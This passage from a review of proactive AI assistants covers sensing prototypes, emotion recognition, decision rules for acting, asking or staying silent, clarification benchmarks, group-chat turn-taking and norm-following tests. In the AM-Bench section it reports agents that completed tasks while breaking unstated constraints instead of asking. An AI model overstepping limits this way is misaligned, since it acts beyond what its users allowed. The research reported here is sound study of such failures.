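The main test also gave the models written descriptions of scenes, so it did not measure how well the system perceives them. To test perception, the researchers matched 300 samples with video and sound from a stock library and their own recordings, in which they blurred sensitive details such as faces. On these samples, ContextAgent with Qwen2.5-7B was right 85 per cent of the time, the same as Qwen2.5-7B with worked examples. GPT-4o with examples reached 89 per cent. The scores are a few points lower than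 on the written descriptions, but the samples also differ, so perception may not explain the whole drop.

### ProAgent: sensing on demand

A camera that runs all day drains the battery of a pair of glasses and produces far more pictures than a model can usefully process. Taking fewer pictures saves power but misses events. If an event is visible for d seconds and the camera takes a picture every T seconds, the chance of catching it at least once is

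p = min(1, d / T)

provided that the event is equally likely to start at any point between two pictures. Suppose the user spends ten seconds looking at a museum label. With a picture every minute, the camera has a one-in-six chance of catching this. With a picture every five seconds it is certain to, but it takes 720 pictures an hour instead of 60.

In *ProAgent*, a follow-up by much of the ContextAgent team, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to get most of the benefit of the fast rate while using fewer resources. They found that a low rate did little harm while the user stayed still but missed important events when her surroundings were changing. ProAgent therefore keeps its low-power sensors on and uses them to control the camera. It normally takes one picture a minute, but takes one every five seconds if the motion sensor shows that the user is moving or if she is near a place such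 as a shop, station, restaurant or museum.

These triggers are crude, since a person strolling down a street and a person comparing headphones in a shop may both be moving. So a vision-language model uses each picture and the other sensor data to predict whether the user needs help. If it predicts that she does, the camera stays at the fast rate. Otherwise, the camera can return to the slow one. ProAgent also ignores repeats of the same trigger for 20 seconds, because otherwise a long walk would keep switching the camera back to the fast rate after the model had found no need for help.

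The model's control over the camera mattered more than the lightweight triggers. When the researchers removed that control, the system's F1 score, which reflects both missed needs and mistaken offers, fell by 21.2 per cent. Removing the triggers lowered it by 3.1 per cent.

For the main test, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities. They wore smart glasses or a chest camera, and carried a phone that recorded sound, motion and location. Afterwards they watched their recordings and marked the periods when they would have accepted help and what kind they would have wanted. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average. An offer counted as correct if it fell within one of them.

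Yang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five alternatives, including two versions of ContextAgent whose camera responded only to motion. They report that ProAgent had up to 27.7 per cent higher accuracy, 20.5 per cent fewer false offers and 9.2 per cent fewer missed needs. It used the camera at 0.86 times the rate of the best alternative. Its hourly battery use was 12.1 per cent above idle on one pair of glasses and 4.2 per cent above on the phone, but the prototype still needed an external battery for long sessions.

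The same 20 people then rated the help on a five-point scale. More than 85 per cent agreed that its timing was appropriate, and 75 per cent found the content useful. For 75 per cent the help was not intrusive, and the rest were neutral. Eighty-five per cent would be willing to use the system in daily life. Participants complained that some of the alternatives reacted to subway advertisements while the participants were looking at their phones, or asked whether they needed help instead of just giving the arrival time.

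These are encouraging results for a prototype, but the participants rated help that the systems generated from recorded situations. Someone who approves of a reminder on a screen may feel differently about it in the middle of a conversation. The participants were also young, with an average age of 24, and worked or studied at universities. Ninety per cent had never used a proactive assistant before. Nobody asked the friends, shop assistants and fellow passengers in the recordings what they thought, and their consent is a separate problem.

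ProAgent's way of saving power also suits shopping and travel better than social life. If Ana's weekly meeting took place in an office, everybody would be sitting still and no shop or station would be nearby, so the camera would stay at one picture a minute. It would have less than a two per cent chance of catching a one-second look between two colleagues after Ben's question, and even at the fast rate the chance would be only 20 per cent. The microphone would pick up the conversation, but ProAgent does not use speech to speed up the camera. A designer who cared about meetings could add that trigger, but the camera would then take many more pictures of people talking.

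### Cues that matter later

Some cues become useful only hours or days after the agent observes them. For instance, a user may need to tell a colleague something and run into him at work two days later. ContextAgent and ProAgent mostly use history to infer what the user needs now, so they might treat the encounter as an ordinary greeting.

Xu and colleagues designed ProMemAgent for such cases. When it stores an event, a language model describes future situations where the event could matter, including the place, the activity and the people involved. When one of those people appears, the agent can find the earlier event even if the two scenes have little else in common. It also links events to later developments, so it won't remind the user to pass on a message she has already delivered.

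Their benchmark consists of 1,000 timelines with 200 events each. On average, more than 100 unrelated events occur between the user forming an intention and the agent having to decide whether to remind her. Each story comes in four versions. In one the user needs a reminder, and in the others she has no opportunity to act, has already dealt with the matter, or never formed the intention. ProMemAgent's F1 score was 9.7 points higher than the strongest alternative's. The test concerns errands and promises more than tact, but a meeting assistant also needs to recall earlier information at the right time. When somebody asks about Ana's next week, it has to recall her evening message asking it never to mention her appointments.

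### Three steps from a cue to a state of mind

Suppose the camera shows two of Ana's colleagues standing close together by a window. An agent might conclude that they are upset in three steps. It detects that they are standing close, interprets this cue as a private conversation, and infers that they are upset. Each step could be wrong even if the one before it is right. They may be standing close because they are looking at the same phone, and if they are talking privately, they may be planning a birthday party.

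The steps also differ in how they can be checked. Rewatching the video would settle how close the two people stood. Somebody who knows the office could probably tell whether people go to that window to talk in private. To find out whether the two are upset, the agent would have to ask them, and they might not want to say.

Errors compound from one step to the next. In an invented example, an agent detects a cue correctly 95 per cent of the time, interprets a correctly detected cue correctly 80 per cent of the time, and then infers the right state of mind 60 per cent of the time. All three steps succeed in only about 46 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6). A system that reports only "they are upset" doesn't show how uncertain each step is.

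The tests of ContextAgent and ProAgent score the final decision to help, so they don't give a separate error rate for each step. Individual mistakes can still be sorted by step. Blurred or blocked pictures sometimes misled ProAgent's model about what was in front of the user, which is a detection error. The alternatives that reacted to subway advertisements detected them correctly but wrongly assumed the user was paying attention to them. When ProAgent compared prices for cheap groceries, it correctly inferred that the user was browsing but wrongly inferred that she wanted to save money on them.

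Better cameras would reduce the errors caused by blur, but not the errors involving groceries. To address the latter, Yang and colleagues let users tell the system what they did not want, and stored each complaint with the place and activity it applied to. This reduced false offers by 5.8 per cent.

ProAgent also estimates the user's interest by comparing successive pictures. If enough visual details match, it treats the user as paying attention to something rather than walking past it. Without this check and another that blocks repeated messages, false offers rose by 5.3 per cent and the number of reminders nearly doubled. A rough guess about attention can therefore be useful, though it will still fail when someone stands in front of a shop window to wait for a friend.

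Interpretation is harder to test for social cues than for shopping, because the right answer depends on local customs. (The section after next covers tests of whether models recognise norms in video.) Researchers have studied the third step much more, mostly as emotion recognition.

### What voices reveal about feelings

Emotion recognition systems usually learn from recordings that observers have labelled by judging how the speaker sounds. The systems learn to predict that judgement, which may be quite different from the speaker's own account of their emotions.

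El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured this gap. They looked at two dimensions of emotion. Activation runs from calm to excited, and valence from negative to positive. They trained models on observers' labels for 237 hours of podcasts, then tested them on other recordings for which the speakers had rated their own feelings. The measure was the concordance correlation coefficient, which for two sets of ratings x and y is

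CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

It equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and is near 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when one set is consistently higher than the other. The most natural recordings were 273 unscripted monologues, which the speakers rated right after giving them.

| Comparison on the monologues | Activation | Valence |
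|---|---|---|
| Observers and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Voice model and observers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Voice model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text model and observers | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Text model and speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The voice model was fairly good at predicting how excited a speaker sounded to others, but almost useless at predicting how excited the speaker felt. The first row suggests this is because the human observers did no better, so a model that copied them perfectly would have failed too. Both models and the observers did somewhat better on valence.

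The speakers' ratings may be unreliable, because each speaker gave one rating for about two minutes of speech, during which feelings can change. Agreement was much higher, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence, in a set of acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves while watching the recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably because these speakers were judging their own performance from the outside, much as an observer would.

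They also found that valence was easier to predict when a monologue seemed personally significant to its speaker. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, rated this significance from 1 to 5. At level 5, the same model's predictions of valence agreed with the speakers' own ratings at 0.8, compared with nearly zero at levels 1 and 2. People may show more of what they feel when they talk about something that matters to them. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings for obvious errors. An agent could still reasonably trust its reading of Ana's account of her illness more than its reading of her remarks about the printer.

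### The dispute over faces

Psychologists have long disagreed about how reliably facial expressions show emotion. Some hold that a few basic emotions have typical expressions that people recognise across cultures. Others reply that people express the same emotion in many ways, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. For example, someone who frowns at a screen may be angry, concentrating or short-sighted.

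A study with a talking robot supports doubts about reading emotions from faces. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk with the robot twice, for about five minutes each time. One program classified their facial expressions, while GPT-4 analysed what they said. The participants then reported what they had felt. The analysis of their words was considerably more reliable than the analysis of their faces. Participants tended to look serious and concentrated even when they were enjoying themselves, which the researchers call a "poker face" effect. Earlier research that they cite also suggests that face programs are often unreliable when people look serious or neutral.

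The study was small, took place in a laboratory and used an older program to read faces. The comparison may also favour the text analysis, because GPT-4 had steered each conversation towards a chosen emotion before it judged the result. People may show less expression to a robot than to a friend. But an agent in glasses or a video call will often see the same serious, attentive expression, and an agent that mistakes it for displeasure might change the subject just when people are most interested.

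Newer models can read faces better than that program, though how much better depends on how researchers measure it. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a face labeled "sadness" that two models called neutral and another called surprised. One of the models that answered neutral described relaxed eyebrows and a closed mouth without a distinct curve, and concluded that the face showed no strong emotion. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, argues that scoring models by their written answers understates their ability, and that scoring them differently can move them from below to above the level of agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotion.

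These findings are compatible because agreement with experts and agreement with the person are different standards. A model could label every photograph as an expert would and still be wrong about how the people in them felt. The expert's standard is right for some purposes. If Cleo asks whether she looked bored in her presentation, she needs an observer's impression. But if the agent has to decide whether Ana is well enough to take on another project, how she looks is poor evidence.

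Software agents face the same problem with written messages, where people can word things to hide what they feel. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) includes a test in which models identify openly expressed and deliberately concealed emotions in text, choosing from the same 62 categories for both. As its title indicates, a model that is good at perceiving emotions, reasoning about them or responding to them is not necessarily good at the other two. A model that correctly identifies hidden resentment in Ben's email may still write a reply that makes it worse.

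An agent can limit the harm from a wrong inference by storing what it observed separately from what it inferred. If Ben's replies shrink from a paragraph to a single word, the agent could record that his last three replies were one word each and that he may be annoyed or busy, rather than recording only that he is angry. If the agent later learns that he was typing on his phone on a crowded train, the record will still be accurate, and the agent will not have treated him as angry in the meantime.

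## Deciding whether to ask, act or stay silent

An agent can seldom be certain from cues what somebody wants, so it has to act, ask first or stay silent based on a probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) showed how to treat the choice among these three options as a single decision. A mixed-initiative interface is one in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted an appointment, or opened her calendar and filled in the details.

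### The calculation

Suppose Ana has a client call at three o'clock and a train ticket for the same hour. The client has offered four o'clock as an alternative, and the agent could accept. But Ana may be planning to take the call on the train. Let p be the probability that she wants the call moved, b the benefit of moving it if she does, c the cost of moving it if she doesn't, and k the cost of asking her. Compared with doing nothing, the options are worth

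- acting: pb − (1 − p)c
- asking: pb − k
- silence: 0

The formula for asking assumes that Ana's answer is reliable, so that the agent moves the call only if she wants it moved. It also simplifies Horvitz's version, in which each outcome has its own value and the value of asking depends on whether the user wanted help.

Let b = 10, c = 30 and k = 2, for example in minutes of Ana's time. Asking is better than silence if 10p is more than 2, which means p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking if the expected loss from a mistake, 30(1 − p), is less than the 2 lost by asking, which means p is above about 0.93. The agent should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act when p is higher.

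Suppose instead that Ana is giving a talk, and the agent can reach her only with a message that appears on the big screen. Moving the call would have the same consequences as before, but the penalty for asking is now 8. Asking is better than silence only above a probability of 0.8. Acting is better than silence above 0.75, and from 0.8 up it is also better than asking. So asking is never the best option, and the agent should stay silent below 0.75 and act above it.

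| p | Acting | Asking at her desk (k = 2) | Asking during the talk (k = 8) | Best at her desk | Best during the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −26 | −1 | −7 | Silence | Silence |
| 0.50 | −10 | 3 | −3 | Ask | Silence |
| 0.80 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Ask | Act |
| 0.95 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Act | Act |

Asking can be the best choice for some value of p only if k is less than bc/(b + c), which is 7.5 in this example.

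The agent knows as much about Ana's wishes in one setting as in the other, but the right choice differs in the two middle rows. The audience makes staying silent the better choice at 0.5 and acting without asking the better choice at 0.8. Acting at 0.8 would often be reckless, because an audience tends to raise the penalty for mistakes as well as for questions. If the agent were about to put a document on the big screen rather than move a call, the penalty for an error might be 90 instead of 30, and the agent should then act only above 0.9.

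An audience can also make answers less reliable. Ana might tap "yes" just to clear the message from the screen. If her answer is wrong one time in ten, then at p = 0.5, with the same penalty for asking as at her desk, asking is worth 4.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 1 instead of 3.

### Where the numbers could come from

LookOut estimated p with a text classifier, which Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The program then kept learning from its user by storing a message as another relevant example if she opened her calendar soon after reading it. This works for scheduling because what the user does next shows whether the guess was right. Agents that offer social help seldom get such a check. If the agent keeps quiet about the train and Ana never mentions it, she may not have needed help, or she may have missed the call and been too embarrassed to say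 so. A language model can also output a probability, but "0.8" is useful only if people want help in about eight out of ten such cases, and somebody has to collect cases to check that.

LookOut had default values for b and c, which users could change. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, without thinking about how bad each outcome would be, but any threshold implies a judgement about that. If the agent can only act or stay silent, it should act when p is above c/(b + c), so a designer who sets the threshold at 0.5 is treating unwanted help and missing help as equally bad.

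Accuracy scores depend on the same unstated judgement about how bad an unwanted offer is compared with a missed need. Based on the published error rates, ContextAgent, the system for smart glasses, is better than the same model with worked examples in its prompt only if an unwanted offer is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed need.

The harm from a wrong choice also changes from moment to moment. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when her screen has room for an extra window. If she is in a hurry, she loses more when help doesn't come, which raises b and lowers the threshold for acting.

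More recent work tries to include k, the effort a question demands of the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has agents weigh that effort against what they expect to gain from asking. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds, with the largest gains where questions demanded a lot of effort. It still needs a figure for the user's effort, and people differ, so one user might welcome a question that another would find maddening.

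Designers can also easily overlook the effects on people other than the user. When the message appears during Ana's talk, everyone in the room waits while she reads it. If the agent moves the call and she didn't want it moved, the client has to rearrange an afternoon twice. A designer who asks only Ana how much interruptions bother her will set both k and c too low.

### The same scene with different meanings

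Estimating p is hard partly because the same visible situation can mean different things to different people. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, build a model around this point. It has three parts:

- The scene is what an observer could identify: the people, movable objects, the fixed background, and what somebody is doing.
- The context is what the scene means to the person in it. It depends on place, time, bodily state, personal characteristics, and relationships and culture. A living room means one thing if it is your own and another if it is a friend's.
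- Human behaviour factors make a particular action more or less likely. They are the person's attitude to the action, whether she thinks she has the opportunity and ability to do it, her motivation, and a trigger that sets it off.

Jung and colleagues use "context" more narrowly than the rest of this discussion, where social context includes what they call the scene. In their example, a man boards a bus after work and listens to music on his phone. The scene is a passenger with a phone. Given the hour and his stress, the music is his usual way of getting some relief, and an agent that took the phone as a sign that he was free to deal with email would misunderstand him.

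The model is the basis for five design principles. An agent should match its help to what the user is doing, so it shouldn't propose a new life goal to someone halfway through a simple task. It should consider how the user experiences the situation, choose a suitable moment, and adjust the strength and form of its help. Finally, it should let the user postpone, reject or change its suggestions.

Under the model, a calendar clash alone cannot determine p for Ana's train, because some travellers see a train as a quiet place to work and others expect their calls to drop. The fourth principle also adds that help can vary in degree, which the calculation leaves out. The agent might move the call, draft a message to the client, or just display the two times side by side.

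However, the model doesn't include a way to choose between principles when they conflict. Respecting Ana's control would mean asking her, while good timing would mean leaving her alone during her talk, and deciding which matters more requires something like the calculation. The agent also can't observe much of what Jung and colleagues call context, including hormones and heart rate. They describe the work as conceptual and not yet empirically validated, and LG Electronics both co-authored and sponsored it. The model is useful for finding reasons an estimate of p might be wrong, but nobody has shown that agents designed with it choose better.

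### Waiting

The agent does not always have to choose among the three options immediately. If the client will hold the four o'clock slot until Ana finishes her talk, the agent should wait until then to ask, because the penalty for asking will be 2 again.

LookOut used a simple form of this. Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before they turned to their calendars. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. If it asked and got no answer, it waited, then apologised and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help.

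*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work without experiments, adds monitoring and deferring to the options. In one example, an agent receives, almost at once, a critical warning from a work system, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The agent should raise the warning immediately, leave the health alert for the next pause, and summarise the school messages later. If the messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they would come first. An agent that calculated p, b, c and k separately for each item might interrupt three times in a minute, although the first interruption makes the next two more annoying.

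### Whether agents ask when a request is incomplete

In experiments, agents built on language models mostly carry on with incomplete instructions instead of asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and made six incomplete versions of each. In these versions, the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about which actions and data were off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every complete and incomplete version three times in each of four harnesses, the software around a model that assembles its input and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

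In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 26.6 per cent in the fourth. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model, so how often an agent asks depends partly on the software around it.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if someone had answered |
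|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. For each run in which the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that an answer would have supplied all the missing information.

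The bottom row matters most for social behaviour. An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. An agent without the constraints finishes as often as before but breaks a rule, and nothing makes it stop. In the calculation's terms, it behaves as if p were close to 1. Norms are mostly unstated constraints, so an agent that reads out a hospital appointment in a meeting can complete its task while breaking one. The agents were not entirely at fault, since some had little sign that a rule existed. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data it may use, which is practical for a directory of files but much less so for a dinner party.

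The value of an answer also depends on when the agent receives it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and then gave it to the agent after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of steps. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a set of short tool-use tasks, this was 0.80 with complete instructions and 0.40 if the agent never learned the goal. Learning the goal at 10 per cent raised it to 0.78, and learning it at 30 per cent raised it only to 0.50. Learning it at 70 per cent didn't help. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway. At 90 per cent it lowered the success rate to 0.25, from 0.33 for agents that never received it, probably because the agents then tried to redo work they had nearly finished. But agents still benefited from learning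 constraints on code repairs at 90 per cent. Some of these comparisons rest on very few tasks, but they suggest that b often shrinks as an agent waits to ask.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents could ask a simulated user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". It may have asked too often, since some of the gaps in the tasks were harmless, but every task had something missing, so the 52 per cent figure alone isn't enough to tell. Newer versions of all three models have since been released and may behave differently.

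How often an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement, since an agent could ask about everything. *CLEAT* (2026) tested agents on a mix of vague and complete instructions and scored whether they asked only about the vague ones. Some training methods produced similar rates of asking but substantially different scores. Agents trained with the method *CLEAT* proposes chose correctly in about 84 per cent of cases, and asked for clarification on 86 per cent of the vague instructions.

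Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only prompt instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. The researchers instead trained a small model with two rewards. One depended on whether the query was really ambiguous. The other measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, so a question like "Could you tell me more?" received little reward if the reply didn't help. The trained model did better than the strongest alternative on three sets of questions, despite being smaller.

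### When agents speak in a group

When two people talk, one can speak when the other stops, but at most pauses in a group conversation, it is someone else's turn. *When2Speak* (2026) gives reasons for an agent to stay silent even when it knows a useful answer: it might interrupt the flow, do another participant's job, or make the conversation harder to follow. For example, if someone in a meeting asks how a new database works and the engineer who built it is on the call, the agent should let her answer.

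An agent also has to work out whom a speaker is addressing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded meetings. A model given sound and video did better than models given only text, but people did better still.

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses about 120,000 decision points from design meetings, episodes of the television series *Friends* and companies' earnings calls. At each one, a model had to say whether a particular participant should speak next, and its answer counted as correct if it matched what the participant did. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate when the participant spoke and the success rate when she didn't, so a model that always speaks gets 50 per cent. The highest score among eight models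 without special training was 64 per cent, on the earnings calls. Most were far too ready to speak, especially when someone had mentioned the participant without addressing her. Further training raised one small model's score on the meetings from 49 to 72 per cent.

Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that models must be trained explicitly for this skill. But the test may make models look worse than they are. Three people who labelled a sample from *Friends* scored only 60 to 66 per cent, and they were right just 28 per cent of the time when a character was mentioned but not addressed. The test treats what someone did next as the correct answer, though other choices could also have been appropriate, especially in a comedy, where scriptwriters choose the next speaker to suit the joke.

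In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking the participants themselves. Eighty-nine people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. Everyone in the group then marked the best point for each message and the range of points where it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear. They agreed fairly well on the range. For 77 per cent of the messages, at least one point was acceptable to the whole group, although everyone agreed on the best point for only 30 per cent.

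Fifteen models then received the messages and had to place them.

| | Matched someone's best point | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders deciding live | 23.7% | 39.7% |
| Models with the next five turns visible | 22.4% | – |
| Models with the whole conversation visible | 57.8% | – |

The models could recognise a good moment afterwards but not as it arrived. When they had to decide during a conversation, they placed messages on average 27 per cent of the way through, whereas participants chose points around the middle. The models were almost never too late. Their written reasoning suggests that they spoke early because they compared speaking with staying silent, when they should have compared it with speaking later. In 93 per cent of the justifications for speaking, the model argued only that the message was relevant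 to the current turn, and in 0.14 per cent it considered whether a better moment might come later. For example, if a group planning a trip mentions the coast in passing, hotel prices there are already relevant, but they will be more welcome when the group discusses where to stay.

Much of the difficulty lies in the task itself, since nobody knows where a conversation will go, and the outsiders did only slightly better than the models. The participants also chose their best points in hindsight. They rejected the messages outright in only 4 per cent of their judgements, which is unsurprising because the messages were written to be useful. The experiment therefore tests when to speak much more than whether to speak. The groups were small, and their members were mostly from American universities and roughly equal in status. In a meeting with a manager and a client, there would be more reasons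 to stay silent.

### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI has put this decision into a consumer product. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature, first released in November 2025, that let users invite up to twenty people by link into a shared conversation with the chatbot. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided from its context when to reply and when to stay quiet. Users could also get a reply by mentioning "ChatGPT" in a message. The trial began in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later OpenAI announced that it was extending the feature to all logged-in users on its main consumer plans.

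Several design details reduced the harm ChatGPT could do by speaking or staying silent at the wrong time. If it wrongly stayed silent, people could call on it with a few words. It could also acknowledge a message with an emoji instead of taking a turn. Each group could write its own instructions for how ChatGPT should respond, which let the group indicate how much it wanted ChatGPT to talk. ChatGPT also did not use its memories of anyone's private conversations, so it could not embarrass a member by revealing them to the group.

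OpenAI did not explain how ChatGPT decided when to speak in group chats, or publish figures on how often it misjudged this. It has since withdrawn group chats. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join one from 9 July 2026, and existing chats were to become read-only. OpenAI said it was simplifying the product, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the turn-taking failed. The "positive" early feedback that OpenAI reported is not good evidence that it worked, either.

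### Whether questions shift the work back to people

Answering an agent's questions takes time, and somebody who must answer five of them before the agent books a meeting room may as well book it herself. Frequent questions can also make the answers unreliable, because people start to approve everything without reading it.

The calculation can account for this through k, but only if k rises with each question. Suppose an agent considers many small questions in a day, each with p = 0.3 and b = 10, so that asking is worth 3 before subtracting k. If k stays at 2, the agent should ask them all. If k starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 with each question, the agent should stop after two, since the third would gain nothing. An agent that treats every question as the first of the day will ask too many.

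Agents can also ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions before it starts a programming task, but only about things that affect the result and that the user is likely to know. It solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The result is promising, but the user was simulated and couldn't get tired of answering. Fewer questions probably mean less effort for the user, though one question that makes Ana search through old contracts takes more effort than three she can answer with a yes.

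Asking fewer questions doesn't always save people effort. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends thirty steps building a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant fiscal rather than calendar quarters. When an agent guesses wrong, people also have to find and fix the error.

The agent can often avoid the choice by taking a smaller step. Horvitz recommended that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. With Ana's train, the agent could draft the message accepting four o'clock and leave it unsent where she will see it. Suppose the draft is worth 8 if she wants the call moved and −1 if she doesn't. Drafting is better than silence when p is above 0.11, better than asking at any p, and better than moving the call outright when p is below about 0.94. It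 also works during her talk, as long as she looks at her drafts before the client's offer expires.

Smaller steps are most useful when the larger one can't be undone, as with reading out Ana's hospital appointment. In that case c is very high, and k is also high because a question may reach her during the appointment. The agent can take a smaller step by saying "She's out until noon", which leaves Ana to decide whether to tell the team the rest.

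## Following familiar norms that nobody has stated

If Ana's assistant read out her hospital appointment, there would be three possible explanations. The agent might not know that people keep medical matters private. It might know this but not notice that the calendar entry is medical and that the whole team is listening. Or it might notice both and read the entry out anyway, because Ben has asked a question and the agent's job is to answer questions. Each failure needs a different remedy. A list of privacy norms, for example, would help only an agent that doesn't already know them.

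Roboticists drew similar distinctions before language models were in wide use. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argued that a robot working with people must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. They also held that, in people, context determines which norms become active. Someone who knows how to behave in a library doesn't think about it at a swimming pool. In the terms used here, learning and representing a norm are knowing, activating it is noticing, and applying it is acting.

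Knowing is the easiest to test, because a researcher can simply ask a model whether an act is acceptable. But the question tells the model that a norm is at stake, so the model doesn't have to notice this for itself. To test noticing and acting, the researcher has to give the agent an ordinary job and leave the norm out of the instructions. The tests below do this to different degrees. They use familiar norms, such as waiting in a queue, which models have met many times in training. (Norms that are absent from the training data are a matter for the next section.)

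### Judging the right action in a video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can judge what someone should do next. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 videos filmed from a participant's viewpoint. In one video, the camera wearer's hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Stepping in to help is cooperative but risky, and moving away is safe but unhelpful. The best of the five options is to get to dry ground first. The model has to choose this action, choose the best justification for it, and mark every option that is at least sensible.

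A language model produced the wrong options by changing details of the situation, so each would be plausible in a slightly different scene. The researchers removed questions that models could answer without seeing the video, and two people checked each remaining question.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification for 53.7 per cent of questions, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. Without the video it scored 22.1 per cent, slightly worse than always choosing the same option. The human score is high partly because the two checkers had to agree on each answer or the researchers settled it. All the annotators were from the United States, so the correct answers also reflect what Americans expect.

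Rezaei and colleagues then read the models' written reasoning on 100 representative tasks and sorted the errors into four types:

- Sensibility errors, in which the model misjudged what behaviour makes sense in the situation. These were the most common.
- Prioritisation errors, in which it recognised several norms but put the wrong one first.
- Perception errors, in which it misread the video.
- Refusals to answer.

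Faulty reasoning about norms accounted for more than 70 per cent of the errors, and faulty perception for less than 25 per cent. Errors in prioritising norms made up a larger share of the errors for better models, and an even larger share for people. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that more capable models struggle more with conflicts between norms. A simpler reading is that these models make fewer errors of other kinds, so most of their remaining errors involve hard conflicts.

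Later models do better on these questions, though by how much is unclear. In a pilot for another benchmark, described below, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action for 66.9 per cent of 543 EgoNormia questions. The older GPT-4o scored 56.7 per cent on the same questions but 45.1 per cent for actions in the original test, so these 543 questions were probably easier.

EgoNormia measures knowledge of norms and some of the skill of matching them to a scene. However, it instructs models to give the most appropriate action, so it doesn't test whether they would consider appropriateness unprompted. It also gives them no goal that could conflict with acting appropriately.

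### Doing what somebody else is doing

A model can understand a scene and still misjudge its own role in it. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about ordinary photographs. The model has to take the camera's position in the scene and choose what it could appropriately do next. In a photograph taken from behind home plate in a baseball game, the right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch, as the umpire would. One wrong answer is to hold the bat ready, which the batter is already doing.

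In many scenes, copying others is fine, such as clapping when the rest of an audience claps. The researchers therefore used only roles that one person at a time can fill, such as the batter or the bride, where copying is clearly a mistake. Some questions also include an option that fits the activity but not the camera's position, such as fielding a ball from the spectators' seats.

| | All questions | Right answer is to do something | Right answer is to watch or wait |
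|---|---|---|---|
| One person, on 200 questions | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 66.1% | 50.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 39.2% | 27.8% | 60.3% |
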